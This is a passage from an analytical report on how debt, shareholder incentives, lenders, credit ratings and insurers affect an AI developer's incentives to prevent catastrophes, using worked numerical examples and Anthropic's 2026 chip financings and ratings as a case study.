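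Now suppose that a failed race also does $1 trillion of harm to outsiders, so that racing has an expected harm to them of $500bn. Neither company's choice changes, because its shares are already worth nothing if the race fails. The indebted company's shareholders still expect $410bn from racing and $400bn from refusing, so they race. The debt-free company's shareholders still expect $460bn from racing and $500bn from refusing, so they refuse. That is the right choice, but they make it only because racing would lower the expected value of their shares.

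Lenders may expect a race, in which case they will pay only about $50bn for a promise of $100bn, ignoring interest. At the time of borrowing, shareholders would then have $50bn in cash and shares worth $410bn, compared with $100bn and $400bn if lenders could rely on them to be careful. Shareholders would be $40bn worse off, which is the whole cost of the race. According to *On Defining the Agency Costs of Debt*, Jensen and Meckling therefore thought that an owner would bear the cost of any risk-shifting that lenders foresaw. But Barnea, Haugen and Senbet argued in 1981 that bondholders bear the cost, and Roberts and Viscione argued in 1984 that shareholders and bondholders share it.

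If Jensen and Meckling were right, shareholders should want to limit their own choices before they borrow, for instance by accepting loan terms that restrict what the company may do. Accident victims cannot bargain for such terms or charge for the risk.

### Risk appetite without much debt

The example company needs more than $80bn of debt, or 16% of its value, before its shareholders prefer to race. AI startups have relied heavily on selling shares. Anthropic had raised $126.8bn in equity by June 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a note for the data firm PitchBook (Rolfes, 2026). Long-term contracts for computing power can act like debt, because the payments are due whether or not the business does well. But Anthropic's contract to pay SpaceX $1.25bn a month until May 2029 let either side leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic was committed to only about $3.75bn at a time.

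The option argument is therefore weak for a developer with little debt. If its shareholders want to take risks, they probably have another reason.

Shareholders may gain from risk in a market where the winner takes most of the profit. Suppose the leading developer will be worth $900bn and the runner-up $100bn. If the developer in second place keeps up its normal precautions, it stays second. If it drops some of them, it has a 20% chance of taking the lead and an 80% chance of failing completely. The gamble is worth $180bn on average, compared with $100bn for staying second, so a trailing developer would take it even with no debt. The leader would refuse the same gamble because it already expects to be worth $900bn.

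This differs from risk-shifting because the trailing company's own value rises. Most of the gain comes from its rival, which has a 20% chance of dropping from $900bn to $100bn, so it loses $160bn on average. Together, the two companies lose $80bn. Trout thinks AI developers are in this kind of race. How much a developer gains by coming first is less clear. Rolfes estimates that a lead on technical tests has a half-life of only six to twelve months, but thinks developers keep customers for longer because switching to another model is costly.

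Venture capital may also encourage gambles, because a fund's managers commonly keep about a fifth of its profits and bear none of its losses. If a $1bn fund is sure to grow to $1.2bn, its managers earn $40m. If it has an even chance of growing to $2.2bn or losing everything, they earn $120m on average, although the fund's expected value falls to $1.1bn. The incentive to gamble on any single company is weaker in a fund that owns many, because losses on one offset profits on the others.

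Unpaid accident claims can have the same effect as debt. Suppose a successful race would make the debt-free company worth $1,020bn, instead of the $920bn assumed earlier. Its shareholders would then prefer to race, because racing would be worth $510bn to them on average, compared with $500bn for not racing. If they had to pay for the $1 trillion of harm that a failed race would do, racing would be worth only $10bn on average and they would refuse. The victims bear losses as lenders do, but receive no interest for taking the risk. For AI developers, this seems a more important source of risk-taking than ordinary debt, because the possible harm is much larger than anything they have borrowed.

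Some risk-taking may be a mistake. Trout expects overconfidence in a young industry with many venture-backed startups, and a winner's curse, in which the most optimistic competitor goes ahead. If the debt-free company's leaders believed the original race had a 60% chance of success, they would value it at $552bn and race, even though the true odds made it a bad bet for their own shareholders.

None of these arguments gives shareholders a reason to want a disaster for its own sake. Event C would wipe out the example company's shareholders, so they would accept a higher chance of it only in exchange for something, such as the profit from an earlier release. The dangerous decisions are therefore those in which the same shortcut brings both profit and risk. Some safety failures, such as a badly configured server from which thieves could steal a model, bring no profit, and shareholders should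 be glad to have them fixed if the repair is cheap.

### Future profits and the people in charge

Merton's model assumes that a company lasts for one period and then pays everyone off. A real company that fails also loses its future profits, which gives its shareholders a reason to be careful. Suppose the indebted company would earn another $30bn, not included in the figures above, if it survived. Proceeding carefully would then be worth $430bn to shareholders and racing $425bn, so they would prefer to be careful. They would do so whenever the additional profits exceeded $20bn.

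*Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) applied this idea to American banks. The government insured their deposits at a fixed price, so riskier banks were not charged more and depositors had no reason to object to the risk. The system still seemed to work well for most of fifty years, until the early 1980s. Keeley argued that limited competition had made a bank's charter, its licence to operate, valuable. When competition increased, charters lost value, and banks responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital. Later studies of charter values and risk have had mixed results.

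An AI developer that expects decades of high profits has a lot to lose. If competitors drive those profits down, it has less reason to be careful, and its restraint could weaken just as the race becomes more intense. Future profits are also a poor defence in a winner-take-all market, because the developer in second place may not expect any.

A company that will need to raise money again has a related reason for restraint. Jensen and Meckling noted that a manager with a reputation for exploiting investors would get worse terms in future, which would add to the benefits of what they called "sainthood". AI developers return to investors often, so this should matter to them. But this incentive protects investors rather than the public, and a developer could treat its lenders well while exposing the public to large risks.

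The argument also assumes that managers do what is best for shareholders. A founder with 2% of the example company's shares has a stake worth $8bn if the company is careful. If it races, the founder has an even chance of $16.4bn or nothing. Racing therefore raises the stake's expected value by 2.5%, to $8.2bn. An outside investor with a small holding might take that gamble, but most people would not risk a fortune for so small a gain.

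Paying managers in shares can encourage them to take risks that benefit shareholders. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury made senior managers at rescued companies take more of their pay in shares. In *Shareholder Opportunism in a World of Risky Debt*, Squire (2010) objected that this aligned managers more closely with shareholders when the more serious conflict was between shareholders and creditors. The same objection applies to paying an AI developer's staff largely in shares if the aim is to protect people outside the company.

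Some AI developers have tried to separate management from shareholders by legal means. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance its mission against shareholder returns. It also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust so that trustees with no financial stake in the company could choose some of its directors. In the worked example, such a board could legally turn down the extra $10bn for shareholders to spare outsiders a possible $1 trillion of harm.

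Whether it would do so depends on who holds power in practice. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for striking the wrong balance, so potential victims cannot enforce it. In June 2026, before Anthropic published its prospectus, Rolfes wrote that investors did not yet know whether a special class of shares would give the founders control, or whether the trust would keep its status. Rolfes treated the company's governance as a risk for investors, which at least suggests that professional investors thought the arrangements might cost them money.

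### Safety spending that mostly benefits lenders

Debt can also discourage a company from making worthwhile investments, because shareholders may refuse to pay for an improvement if most of the benefit would go to lenders. The economist Stewart Myers described this problem, now known as debt overhang, in 1977.

An AI developer in financial trouble might have assets of $110bn, debts of $100bn and a 20% chance of an accident that would destroy $60bn of its assets. Removing that risk would cost $5bn, which shareholders would have to provide.

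1. Without the spending, the shares are worth $8bn on average: an 80% chance of $10bn, and otherwise nothing. The lenders' claim is worth $90bn.
2. With the spending, the shares are worth $10bn and the lenders' claim is worth the full $100bn.
3. The spending therefore creates $12bn of value for $5bn, but shareholders receive only $2bn of it. They refuse to pay.

Lenders could solve the problem by giving up part of what they are owed. If they reduced the debt to $96bn on condition that the company paid for the safety work, shareholders would have $14bn less the $5bn spent, or $9bn, up from $8bn. Lenders would have $96bn instead of $90bn. A single bank might well agree to this, but thousands of bondholders would find it much harder, since each would prefer that the others accept less.

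Debt overhang matters far less for a healthy company. If the developer had $500bn of assets, its shareholders would bear the whole $60bn loss and would pay $5bn to avoid a 20% chance of it. Debt overhang also adds little to the problem of extreme disasters, because most of the benefit of preventing event C would go to victims rather than lenders.

### Debts that fall due only in insolvency

Squire identified a way for shareholders to profit at lenders' expense without taking more risk themselves. It depends on contingent debts, which a company has to pay only if some uncertain event occurs. Examples include guarantees and credit default swaps, which pay out if a bond or similar debt defaults. The company receives a fee, or premium, for promising to pay. Who gains and who loses depends on whether the event occurs and whether the company is solvent at the time.

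| | Event does not occur | Event occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Company solvent | Shareholders keep the premium | Shareholders bear the payment |
| Company insolvent | Lenders recover slightly more, thanks to the premium | Lenders share the assets with another claimant |

Shareholders lose only in the top right-hand box. If the event tends to happen when the company is already insolvent, shareholders collect the premium and almost never bear the cost. Squire calls the pursuit of such debts "correlation-seeking".

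Squire's numerical example has a company with $125 of assets that owes a lender $100. It faces a 10% chance of a slump that would cut the value of its assets by 40%, to $75, and leave the lender $25 short. The lender's expected loss is therefore $2.50. The company now promises to pay someone else $25 if a certain event happens, which also has a 10% chance. In the extreme case, the event and the slump always happen together:

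1. The buyer of the promise knows that the company will be insolvent when it has to pay, and so offers a premium of only $1.52.
2. In the slump, the company's $126.52 of assets shrinks to $75.91.
3. The lender has $100 of the $125 in claims, so it receives 80% of the assets, or $60.73, instead of the $75 it would have received before.
4. Multiplied by the 10% chance of a slump, this costs the lender $1.43, which raises its expected loss by 57%.
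5. Shareholders keep the premium in the other 90% of cases, a gain of about $1.37.

If the event and the slump are unrelated, the lender's expected loss rises by only 0.3%. An ordinary loan of $25 would raise it by 13%. A debt with a 10% chance of falling due can harm the lender more than four times as much as a debt that is certain to fall due, because the company receives so little money in return.

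Racing makes shares riskier, and a nervous founder might refuse to race for that reason. Correlation-seeking usually makes shares safer, because the added liabilities come due when the shares are already worthless. That makes it more tempting to a cautious manager than ordinary risk-shifting is. Squire believes correlation-seeking helps explain the fall of the insurer AIG in 2008. AIG had sold credit default swaps on securities backed by risky mortgages and then bought large amounts of similar securities, so its assets collapsed in value just as it had to pay out on the swaps. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a similar combination. The pattern fits Squire's theory, but it also fits the more common view that these companies were reckless, and three failures are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

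An AI developer's liability for a catastrophe is also a contingent debt, but the future victims pay the developer no premium. Its reward is instead whatever it earns from the risky product. Squire also considers a liability large enough to bankrupt the company by itself. In that case the correlation is always high, and lenders lose more than they would from an ordinary loan of the same size. Event C is an example.

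A developer could add to the problem by contract, for example by guaranteeing the debts of a firm that builds data centres for it. That firm would be most likely to default if demand for the developer's models collapsed, when the developer might also be insolvent. A promise to compensate every business customer for a failure that hit them all at once would have much the same effect. Lenders could use loan terms to restrict such promises, but Squire doubts that they often would. Checking up on a borrower is expensive for a lender with a small claim, so many lenders charge all borrowers a higher rate instead, which gives no borrower a reason to behave better. Lenders who expect a government rescue will not check at all.

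### How indebted companies behave

On its own, the option argument predicts that companies close to bankruptcy will gamble, but the evidence is divided. Companies normally respond to uncertainty by delaying investment until they know more, but Eisdorfer (2008) found that companies in financial distress invested more when markets were volatile, as risk-shifting would predict.

American oil and gas producers did the opposite. They have to disclose how much they spend on exploratory wells, which look for new deposits, and on development wells, which tap known ones. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, studied 184 of these companies and found that 26.4% of exploratory wells failed, compared with 4.3% of development wells. Exploration could also bring very large returns, so a desperate company could have gambled on it. Yet companies whose debt was in the top quarter of the sample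 devoted 21.6% less of their investment to exploration, relative to the average. A one-standard-deviation increase in debt was associated with an 8.5% reduction in that share.

Companies might borrow more because they already plan to take fewer risks, so Gilje (2015), a longer draft of the study, used the collapses in oil and gas prices in 1998 and 2008. These affected companies differently, depending on how much they already owed and on their mix of oil and gas. The estimated probability of default rose from 3% to 44% at the companies whose debts became heaviest, and from 4% to 18% at companies that had started with similar debts. Compared with this second group, the harder-hit companies cut exploration's share of their spending by about 24 percentage points, or about 75% of the average share. The sample includes only 16 bankruptcies, but those companies had also become more cautious the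 year before they failed.

The cuts were concentrated among companies with more bank debt, shorter loans and stricter covenants, which are loan conditions that let the lender intervene if the borrower breaks them. No covenant in the sample limited exploration itself. Gilje concludes that the banks influenced exploration indirectly, through conditions on the borrower's finances.

*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) helps to reconcile the two sets of results. Among industrial companies hit by hurricanes, those in moderate distress moved into riskier and less valuable lines of business, while those in severe distress did not, because they had broken covenants and their creditors had taken more control. This suggests that the temptation to gamble is real and is strongest in companies that have enough debt to benefit but are not in enough trouble for lenders to have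 stepped in.

These studies apply most directly to an AI developer that has borrowed heavily from banks, and much less to a startup financed by selling shares. But AI suits a last gamble because it can produce results quickly. Gilje argued that an oil well takes at most a few months, so a successful one could rescue a company in time, whereas most research is too slow. AI models can change a company's fortunes about as quickly as a well. By Rolfes's figures, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9bn at the end of 2025 to $47bn in late May 2026.

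Whether debt reduces spending on safety is a separate question. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) examined injury records from 2002 to 2009 for 25,380 American workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's debt, about 22% of its assets, was associated with 5.6% more injuries the following year, and 6.5% more injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. Injuries were related to a company's debt in the previous two years but not in later years, which makes it less likely that accidents were causing the borrowing. Still, they warn against treating this as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

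Their case rests partly on three events that changed how much cash companies had: a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the credit squeeze of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the price of oil. Companies that gained cash generally had fewer injuries, and companies that lost it had more, particularly if they were already in debt. The three events affected different companies, so it is unlikely that something else explains all three results.

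Companies probably spent less on safety because they were short of money, not because they wanted more risk. Companies with more injuries were worth less, so shareholders do not seem to have gained from the lower spending. The benefits of safety work come slowly and are hard to measure, which makes it easy to cut. Wardlaw says in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Debt linked to workplace injuries* that companies short of cash are often "servicing the debt at the expense of softer claims". Cohn and Wardlaw give the example of BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. Investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

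Workplace injuries are much more common than catastrophes, and the victims work for the company, which may have to pay higher wages if the job is dangerous. An AI developer has less reason to protect strangers from a rare disaster, so tests for dangerous abilities in a model could be even easier to cut than safety guards on a machine. This can happen even at a developer with little debt if it runs short of cash.

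Lenders who take control may make the problem worse. Creditor pressure prevented gambles in the oil and hurricane studies, but *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that injuries and illnesses among ordinary employees increase after a company breaks a covenant, because creditors press it to cut costs. Both results make sense if lenders mainly want their money back. A lender with power over a struggling AI developer might press it to cancel an expensive and risky new model, and to lay off the people who test the existing ones.

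## How lenders and rating agencies price AI developers

Lenders can charge a risky borrower more interest, which gives the borrower a reason to become safer and lower its interest bill. They can also have someone else guarantee the loan, but then they have less reason to ask how safe the borrower is. Lenders to Anthropic used both methods in 2026, and the interest they charged puts a rough limit on how much they could have been charging for disaster risk.

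### What a credit spread pays for

The credit spread on a debt is its yield minus the yield on a safe debt of the same maturity, usually a US Treasury bond. Approximately,

credit spread = probability of default × loss given default + risk premium

The probability of default is for one year, and loss given default is the share of the debt that lenders fail to recover. If a borrower has a 2% chance of defaulting each year and lenders would recover 40 cents on the dollar, they need a spread of 2% × 60%, or 1.2 percentage points, to break even. They usually want an additional risk premium because defaults tend to cluster in bad years and some debts are hard to sell quickly. Anyone can look up the total spread on a traded bond, but not how much of it is risk premium.

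Events B and C, with yearly chances of 0.5% and 0.1%, cost the example company's unsecured lenders an average of 0.13% of their money a year. To break even, these lenders need a spread of about 13 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). They need more if the disaster also destroys part of the company's value. Lenders with good enough security or a safe guarantee need no spread for these events.

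| Terms of the $100bn debt | Lenders lose in event B | Lenders lose in event C | Break-even spread (basis points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsecured, company still worth $500bn | 8.9% | 90.2% | 13 |
| Unsecured, disaster cuts value to $250bn | 54.5% | 95.1% | 37 |
| Unsecured, disaster cuts value to $100bn | 81.8% | 98.0% | 51 |
| Fully secured or safely guaranteed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Why lenders should dislike tail risk

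Lenders don't share in a company's successes, so they should object to some risks that shareholders welcome. The $4bn-a-year release discussed earlier would make the example company's shareholders $1.42bn a year better off. Its lenders would expect to lose about $135m a year from the release and would gain nothing unless the company paid them more.

They are also the only investors who lose more in event C than in event B, which gives them a reason to want a disaster contained once it has started. That reason is weak, because halving the harm in event C would be worth only about $9m a year to them, compared with $2.5bn to society.

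Suppose lenders priced the risk correctly and cut their rate as soon as the company became safer. Ruling out event C would then save the company about $90m a year in interest. Adding the $400m that shareholders gain directly makes $490m, still less than a tenth of the $5bn it is worth to society. On the earlier assumption that each $100m of yearly spending halves the remaining chance of event C, correct pricing would raise the amount shareholders want to spend from $147m to about $176m. That is still far below the efficient amount of $512m, because lenders and shareholders together can lose no more than the company is worth.

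Interest rates also respond slowly. Most bonds pay the same rate until they mature, so a company that becomes safer saves nothing until it borrows again. Bank loan rates can adjust sooner. In September 2026, a group of lenders led by Morgan Stanley gave Anthropic a five-year, $15bn credit line whose rate depends on the company's credit rating. Anthropic would pay 0.75 percentage points over a benchmark with an A rating and 1.25 points with BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, according to *Anthropic May Land the Biggest IPO but Not Investment Grade* (Dong, 2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. If Anthropic drew the full $15bn, the lower rating would cost it an extra $75m a year.

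### How contracts shield lenders from a disaster

A disaster might not damage a lender's collateral. If a model helped someone make a pathogen, the chips that ran it would be unharmed, and the lender could still seize and sell them. The lender would lose money only if the disaster reduced what buyers would pay for chips.

Many AI financings use a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), like the separate company that leases chips to Anthropic. An SPV exists only to own certain assets and borrow against them, and the developer's rent repays the lenders. Accident victims have little ground for suing the SPV, because it only owns equipment. The rent may continue even if the developer goes bankrupt, because American law generally requires a bankrupt company to pay both missed and future rent on leased equipment it wants to keep. A developer that still needed its chips would therefore pay the SPV in full,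 and the accident victims would share what was left.

A guarantee adds another company's promise to pay. If the guarantor is financially strong and an AI catastrophe would not hurt it, the lender can ignore the developer's safety and assess only the guarantor.

Security shifts lenders' losses to the unsecured creditors, including victims, while a guarantee shifts them to the guarantor, who then has reason to worry about the developer in the lenders' place. Anthropic's guarantor is also a supplier that profits from selling it more chips, so its interests are closer than a bank's to those of a shareholder.

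### Big Sky and North Star

Anthropic's two largest chip financings of 2026 combined an SPV, security and a guarantee. In June, Apollo and Blackstone arranged the $35bn deal known as Big Sky, in which the SPV issued about $31bn of senior notes and $4.5bn of junior notes, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Broadcom, which develops the chips with Google, promised to cover the shortfall if the rent stopped and the chips then sold for too little. *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (Reuters, via KSL, 2026) puts the limit of that promise at $29bn. Hepp, writing for Chicago Booth, describes the senior notes as a claim on Broadcom's promise and the junior notes as a claim on the chips.

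North Star followed in October and was nearly twice the size. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), a joint press release, describes a new SPV that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. The three banks are arranging the senior loans, and Broadcom is providing support equal to their full amount. Two people familiar with the deal told Reuters these loans came to about $43.5bn. Another $18bn or so is junior debt without Broadcom's support, and Blackstone's funds took half of it at a yield above 10%, according to Gao's *Blackstone: Anthropic May Get Only a "Junk" Rating After Its IPO* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. The two amounts total slightly less than $63bn, and the press release gives no breakdown.

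Broadcom disclosed a formula for the most it might have to pay. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom owes the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding lease amount and whatever the equipment sells for. Suppose Anthropic stops paying when $60bn is outstanding:

1. Broadcom's promise covers 72.5% of $60bn, which is $43.5bn.
2. If the chips sell for $20bn, Broadcom pays the other $23.5bn.
3. Senior lenders with a claim of $43.5bn recover all of it.
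4. Junior lenders get nothing from the sale, and have to rely on whatever the SPV can claim from Anthropic. If the chips had sold for $50bn, they would have shared $6.5bn, or 36% of their $18bn.

Broadcom considers a payout unlikely, according to Dong's *$63 Billion, the Largest AI Infrastructure Financing Ever* (2026), which summarises *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg reports.

The senior lenders are safe only if Broadcom can honour its guarantee. Hepp points out that Broadcom's credit rests on building AI chips, so the guarantee is weakest in the conditions that would trigger it. If several AI companies stopped paying rent at once, their chips would flood the second-hand market and Broadcom would have to pay out while its sales collapsed. Bond insurers got into the same trouble in 2008. An AI disaster that led governments to restrict the whole industry could have this effect, but one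 that ruined only Anthropic probably would not, because other developers would want the chips. Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that the risk would grow if it backed several such deals in a short time.

Hepp also estimated how investors would share the losses if markets sharply marked down AI companies. Shareholders would lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion, and lenders $60 billion to $140 billion. Private-credit funds, and the pension plans and endowments that invest in them, would bear most of the lenders' losses because they hold the junior debt. The estimate is illustrative and models a fall in demand for AI rather than a catastrophe, but lenders lose far less than shareholders, as they do in the example company.

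### What the junior yield implies

| Debt | Lenders mainly depend on | Annual return |
|---|---|---|
| Big Sky senior notes | Broadcom | 5.75% |
| Big Sky junior notes | Anthropic's rent and the chips | about 8.5% |
| North Star junior debt | Anthropic's rent and the chips | above 10% |
| Broadcom's own notes from Anthropic | Anthropic | 9%, or 13% in a "Breach Period" |

The Big Sky yields come from *Anthropic's Credit Rating Revealed* (Xu, 2026), a Chinese summary of documents that the *Financial Times* obtained. The two classes of notes have the same borrower, chips and tenant, so the 2.75-point gap between their yields is a fair measure of how much more investors charged for depending on Anthropic instead of Broadcom.

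Analysts often assume that lenders recover 40% after a default. If the whole gap were compensation for expected losses, the implied probability of default would be

2.75% / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 4.6% a year

or about 21% over five years. The answer is sensitive to the recovery assumption. It falls to 2.75% a year if junior holders would recover nothing, and rises to 6.9% if they would recover 60%.

Even 4.6% probably overstates what investors expected, because part of the gap must be risk premium. The figure also covers every reason the rent might stop, such as rivals undercutting Anthropic's prices, customers spending less on AI, or the company being unable to raise money for its next round of payments.

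The gap can still set a ceiling. If a disaster would wipe out the junior holders completely, they cannot have been charging for more than a 2.75% yearly chance of one. But that ceiling is too high to be much help. Events B and C in the example have a combined chance of 0.6% a year, which would cost junior holders 60 basis points, about a fifth of the gap, if either event wiped them out. The notes could have yielded the same 8.5% whether investors charged for a disaster risk of that size or for none.

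The ceiling also applies to what investors charged for the risk of a disaster, not to how likely one was. Investors who had never considered a disaster would have charged nothing for it. The calculation subtracts the senior yield, so it leaves out any disaster risk in Broadcom's own credit.

Growing alarm about Anthropic is unlikely to be the main reason for the higher return on North Star's junior debt, because one agency that rated both deals became slightly more optimistic between them. North Star had about four times as much junior debt to sell, and investors had already bought a great deal of AI debt. Dong cites a Bloomberg figure of more than $455bn in AI-related financing worldwide in 2026. Morgan Stanley had trouble selling about $300m of bonds for a data centre in Kansas City even after roughly doubling the yield. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return*,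 links the offer to higher financing costs for AI infrastructure generally. Chang also calls the 10%-plus figure a total return, which could include fees as well as interest.

Broadcom's own notes are harder to compare. According to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Anthropic can issue up to $42bn of them to pay rent on Broadcom's chips, and receives no cash. The interest is added to the debt every quarter, so at 9%, each $1bn of notes would grow to about $1.56bn after five years. The notes can convert into shares, so Broadcom would gain if Anthropic did well. A lender without that option would probably want more than 9% for the same risk.

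### Anthropic's debts and commitments

Published figures for what Anthropic owes run from zero to $900bn, mostly because they measure different things.

| Obligation | Amount ($bn) |
|---|---|
| Convertible notes held by Amazon, June 2026 | 6.2 |
| Further convertible notes that Amazon, Broadcom and Alphabet may buy | up to 77 |
| Bank credit line, September 2026 | up to 15 |
| Leases signed but not yet started, June 2026 | 321 |
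| All contractual commitments to 2045, final prospectus | 900.9 |

According to Xu's article, Anthropic had no debt on its own balance sheet at the end of June, but the prospectus shows $6.2bn, all in convertible notes held by Amazon. The most likely explanation is that the notes were counted as shares in the lower figure. There is a case for that, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, regards Anthropic's notes as effectively converted already. But a note is legally a debt until it converts, so the prospectus figure is the one to use.

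The reported size of Anthropic's commitments grew as the company updated its prospectus. Mowshowitz put computing commitments at roughly $800bn in October. Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) reports that a later version of the prospectus gave total commitments of $895.4bn, and the final one $900.9bn. The prospectus lists $70.7bn as due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6bn by the end of 2030, a much longer schedule than the two years one fund manager described to the *Wall Street Journal*. About $186.2bn of the total is in contracts that are conditional or that a party can terminate.

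The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. The total for commitments includes leases. The SPVs' loans are not Anthropic's debt, but Anthropic's rent repays them, so counting both would count the same money twice.

Anthropic had $146.6bn of cash, short-term investments and available credit in September, before it raised more by listing its shares. That is about twice the payments due in the following year. Lenders' doubts are about later payments, which depend on revenue Anthropic has yet to earn.

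If a bankrupt developer broke these contracts, its suppliers could claim damages and would normally rank equally with the victims of a disaster. If suppliers had $100bn of such claims against the example company in event B, every creditor would recover 77 cents on the dollar instead of 91, and the victims' uncompensated loss would rise from $40bn to $103bn. A developer's signed contracts can therefore reduce what victims recover as much as its borrowing does, although suppliers who found new customers for their chips would have smaller claims.

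### The ratings so far

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. It matters most at the boundary between BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, and BB+, because many insurers and pension funds are allowed to hold little or no debt below investment grade. Radar Digital puts the American investment-grade corporate bond market at $8.6 trillion.

Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a smaller rival of Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, rated Anthropic BB+ in June 2026, one notch below investment grade. According to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026), Anthropic gave KBRA its revenue, adjusted operating income and a forecast for the next quarter, but not its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment. KBRA estimated the missing figures and used a risk score in place of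 a full financial model. Xu adds that KBRA did not see detailed terms for the $42bn of Broadcom notes. Anthropic's revenue for the forecast quarter was $11.5bn, above the $10.9bn it had expected.

In October, KBRA again chose BB+ for North Star's junior debt but raised the outlook from stable to positive. Morningstar DBRS, another smaller agency, rated the same debt BB, one notch lower.

In September, Rao (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*, relayed a report that bankers for OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing for investment-grade ratings. Blackstone had been telling investors to expect an investment-grade rating for Anthropic by the end of the year, but in late October, after indications from the rating agencies, it said that a rating in the upper part of the junk range was more likely. Bond investors expected the same, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report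 summarised in International Business Times' *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (2026). As of 23 November, none of the three big agencies had published a rating for Anthropic.

All three rating agencies rated SpaceX investment grade in June 2026, at Baa1, BBB+ and BBB. SpaceX is the nearest comparison to Anthropic and OpenAI, because it combines satellites with AI and was losing money at the time. But GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* notes that SpaceX had $94bn of cash against $66bn of liabilities and depended less on AI than the other two. Unlike Anthropic, SpaceX had also promised in its prospectus to maintain an investment-grade rating. SpaceX sold $25bn of bonds that month, and the rating did not protect investors from losses when the bonds' price fell soon afterwards.

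### What drives a rating

GlobalCapital's main argument is that a high share price reassures lenders, but a company needs free cash flow to repay them. Tony Trzcinka, a fund manager at Impax, thought Anthropic's current balance sheet was good enough for investment grade. He thought the decision would depend on how the agencies treated its future payments, its short history and its circular dealings with suppliers such as Broadcom. Broadcom sells Anthropic chips, lends it money to pay rent and guarantees its landlord's debt.

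KBRA has published more than most about how it judges AI debt. Its *AI Compute Infrastructure* lists the factors it considers: contracted revenue, how much computing the chips do per unit of power, competition from newer hardware, dependence on a few customers, whether another operator could take over, lenders' rights of control, and the usual measures of debt and liquidity. A June 2026 release focuses on what happens when a chip lease ends. The chips may still work, but the lender needs someone who will pay an attractive price to use them. In August, KBRA found that seven big technology companies, including Broadcom, had about $3.2 trillion of commitments and possible guarantee payments, up from $575bn at the end of 2024.

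These factors do not include a safety disaster, though one could affect several of them. Customers might leave, a regulator might close the operator down, and chips might lose their resale value. Hepp comes closer to the subject, mentioning a July 2026 proposal by American lawmakers to let the government shut down the most powerful models. Hepp treats it as a threat to demand for computing, and so to the loans that depend on that demand. A shutdown is probably the most direct way a disaster could hurt a lender with good security, because the lender's claim on the chips ranks ahead of damages awards but the chips could be left idle.

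In the example, the company has a 0.6% yearly chance of a disaster that bankrupts it. Historically, roughly 0.6% of companies that Standard & Poor's rates BB have defaulted within a year, compared with less than 0.2% of those it rates BBB. Disasters alone would therefore give the company about the same default risk as a junk-rated one, even if it had no other risk of default. Moody's might be more lenient, because its ratings also reflect how much lenders would recover, and unsecured lenders would recover 91% in event B. SpaceX's ratings therefore suggest that the agencies either put the chance of a ruinous AI disaster well below 0.6% a year or left it out. This is only suggestive, because ratings are rankings rather than exact probabilities.

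If agencies began to count safety, a developer's borrowing costs could rise by more than lenders expect to lose. Suppose poor safety practices made the example company lose its investment-grade rating and added one percentage point to the rate on its $100bn of debt. It would pay an extra $1bn a year, more than twice what shareholders gain by ruling out event C. The pressure would come from the rules that keep insurers and pension funds out of junk debt. It would work only if agencies could tell safe developers from unsafe ones, which may be difficult, since KBRA had to estimate even Anthropic's cash flow.

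### Loan covenants

Lenders could also add covenants requiring a developer to follow its published safety framework, admit outside testers before each major release, or tell lenders promptly about serious incidents. Press accounts of Anthropic's credit agreement, which the company filed with its prospectus, mention no such covenant, but they cover only a few clauses, so the agreement could still contain one.

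Loan agreements usually require the borrower to obey the law, so a serious violation of California's SB 53 might give lenders a right to intervene. But such clauses commonly apply only when a violation would do major financial damage to the borrower, so they offer little protection against a risk that has not yet caused any harm.

The negotiations over North Star give some idea of what lenders ask for when they have bargaining power. Several banks thought the pay was too low for the risk and considered withdrawing. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent the final weekend persuading them to stay. According to Dong, the banks got a higher interest rate and a stronger promise from Broadcom to cover their losses. The stronger promise gave them even less reason to care how Anthropic tests its models.

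The banks behind Anthropic's $15bn credit line have security now, but they will release it if at least two of the three big agencies rate the company investment grade. Some of the restrictions on the company may lapse at the same time. The banks would then have more to lose from a disaster and less power to influence how Anthropic guards against one.

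## How insurers price, cap or exclude AI losses

Lenders can take security or find a guarantor, but insurers have fewer ways to avoid losses from a disaster because their business is paying for accidents. They can raise premiums, set low policy limits, exclude some classes of loss or refuse to sell coverage. Their choice depends partly on how likely a disaster is, but often more on how much capital they must hold to cover one.

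### Building a premium

The insurer has a 2.6% chance each year of paying the full $1bn limit of the example company's policy, so its expected loss is $26m a year. An annual premium of $26m would cover its claims on average, but the insurer needs $1bn in the year a disaster happens. Its shareholders must put up whatever the premium doesn't cover.

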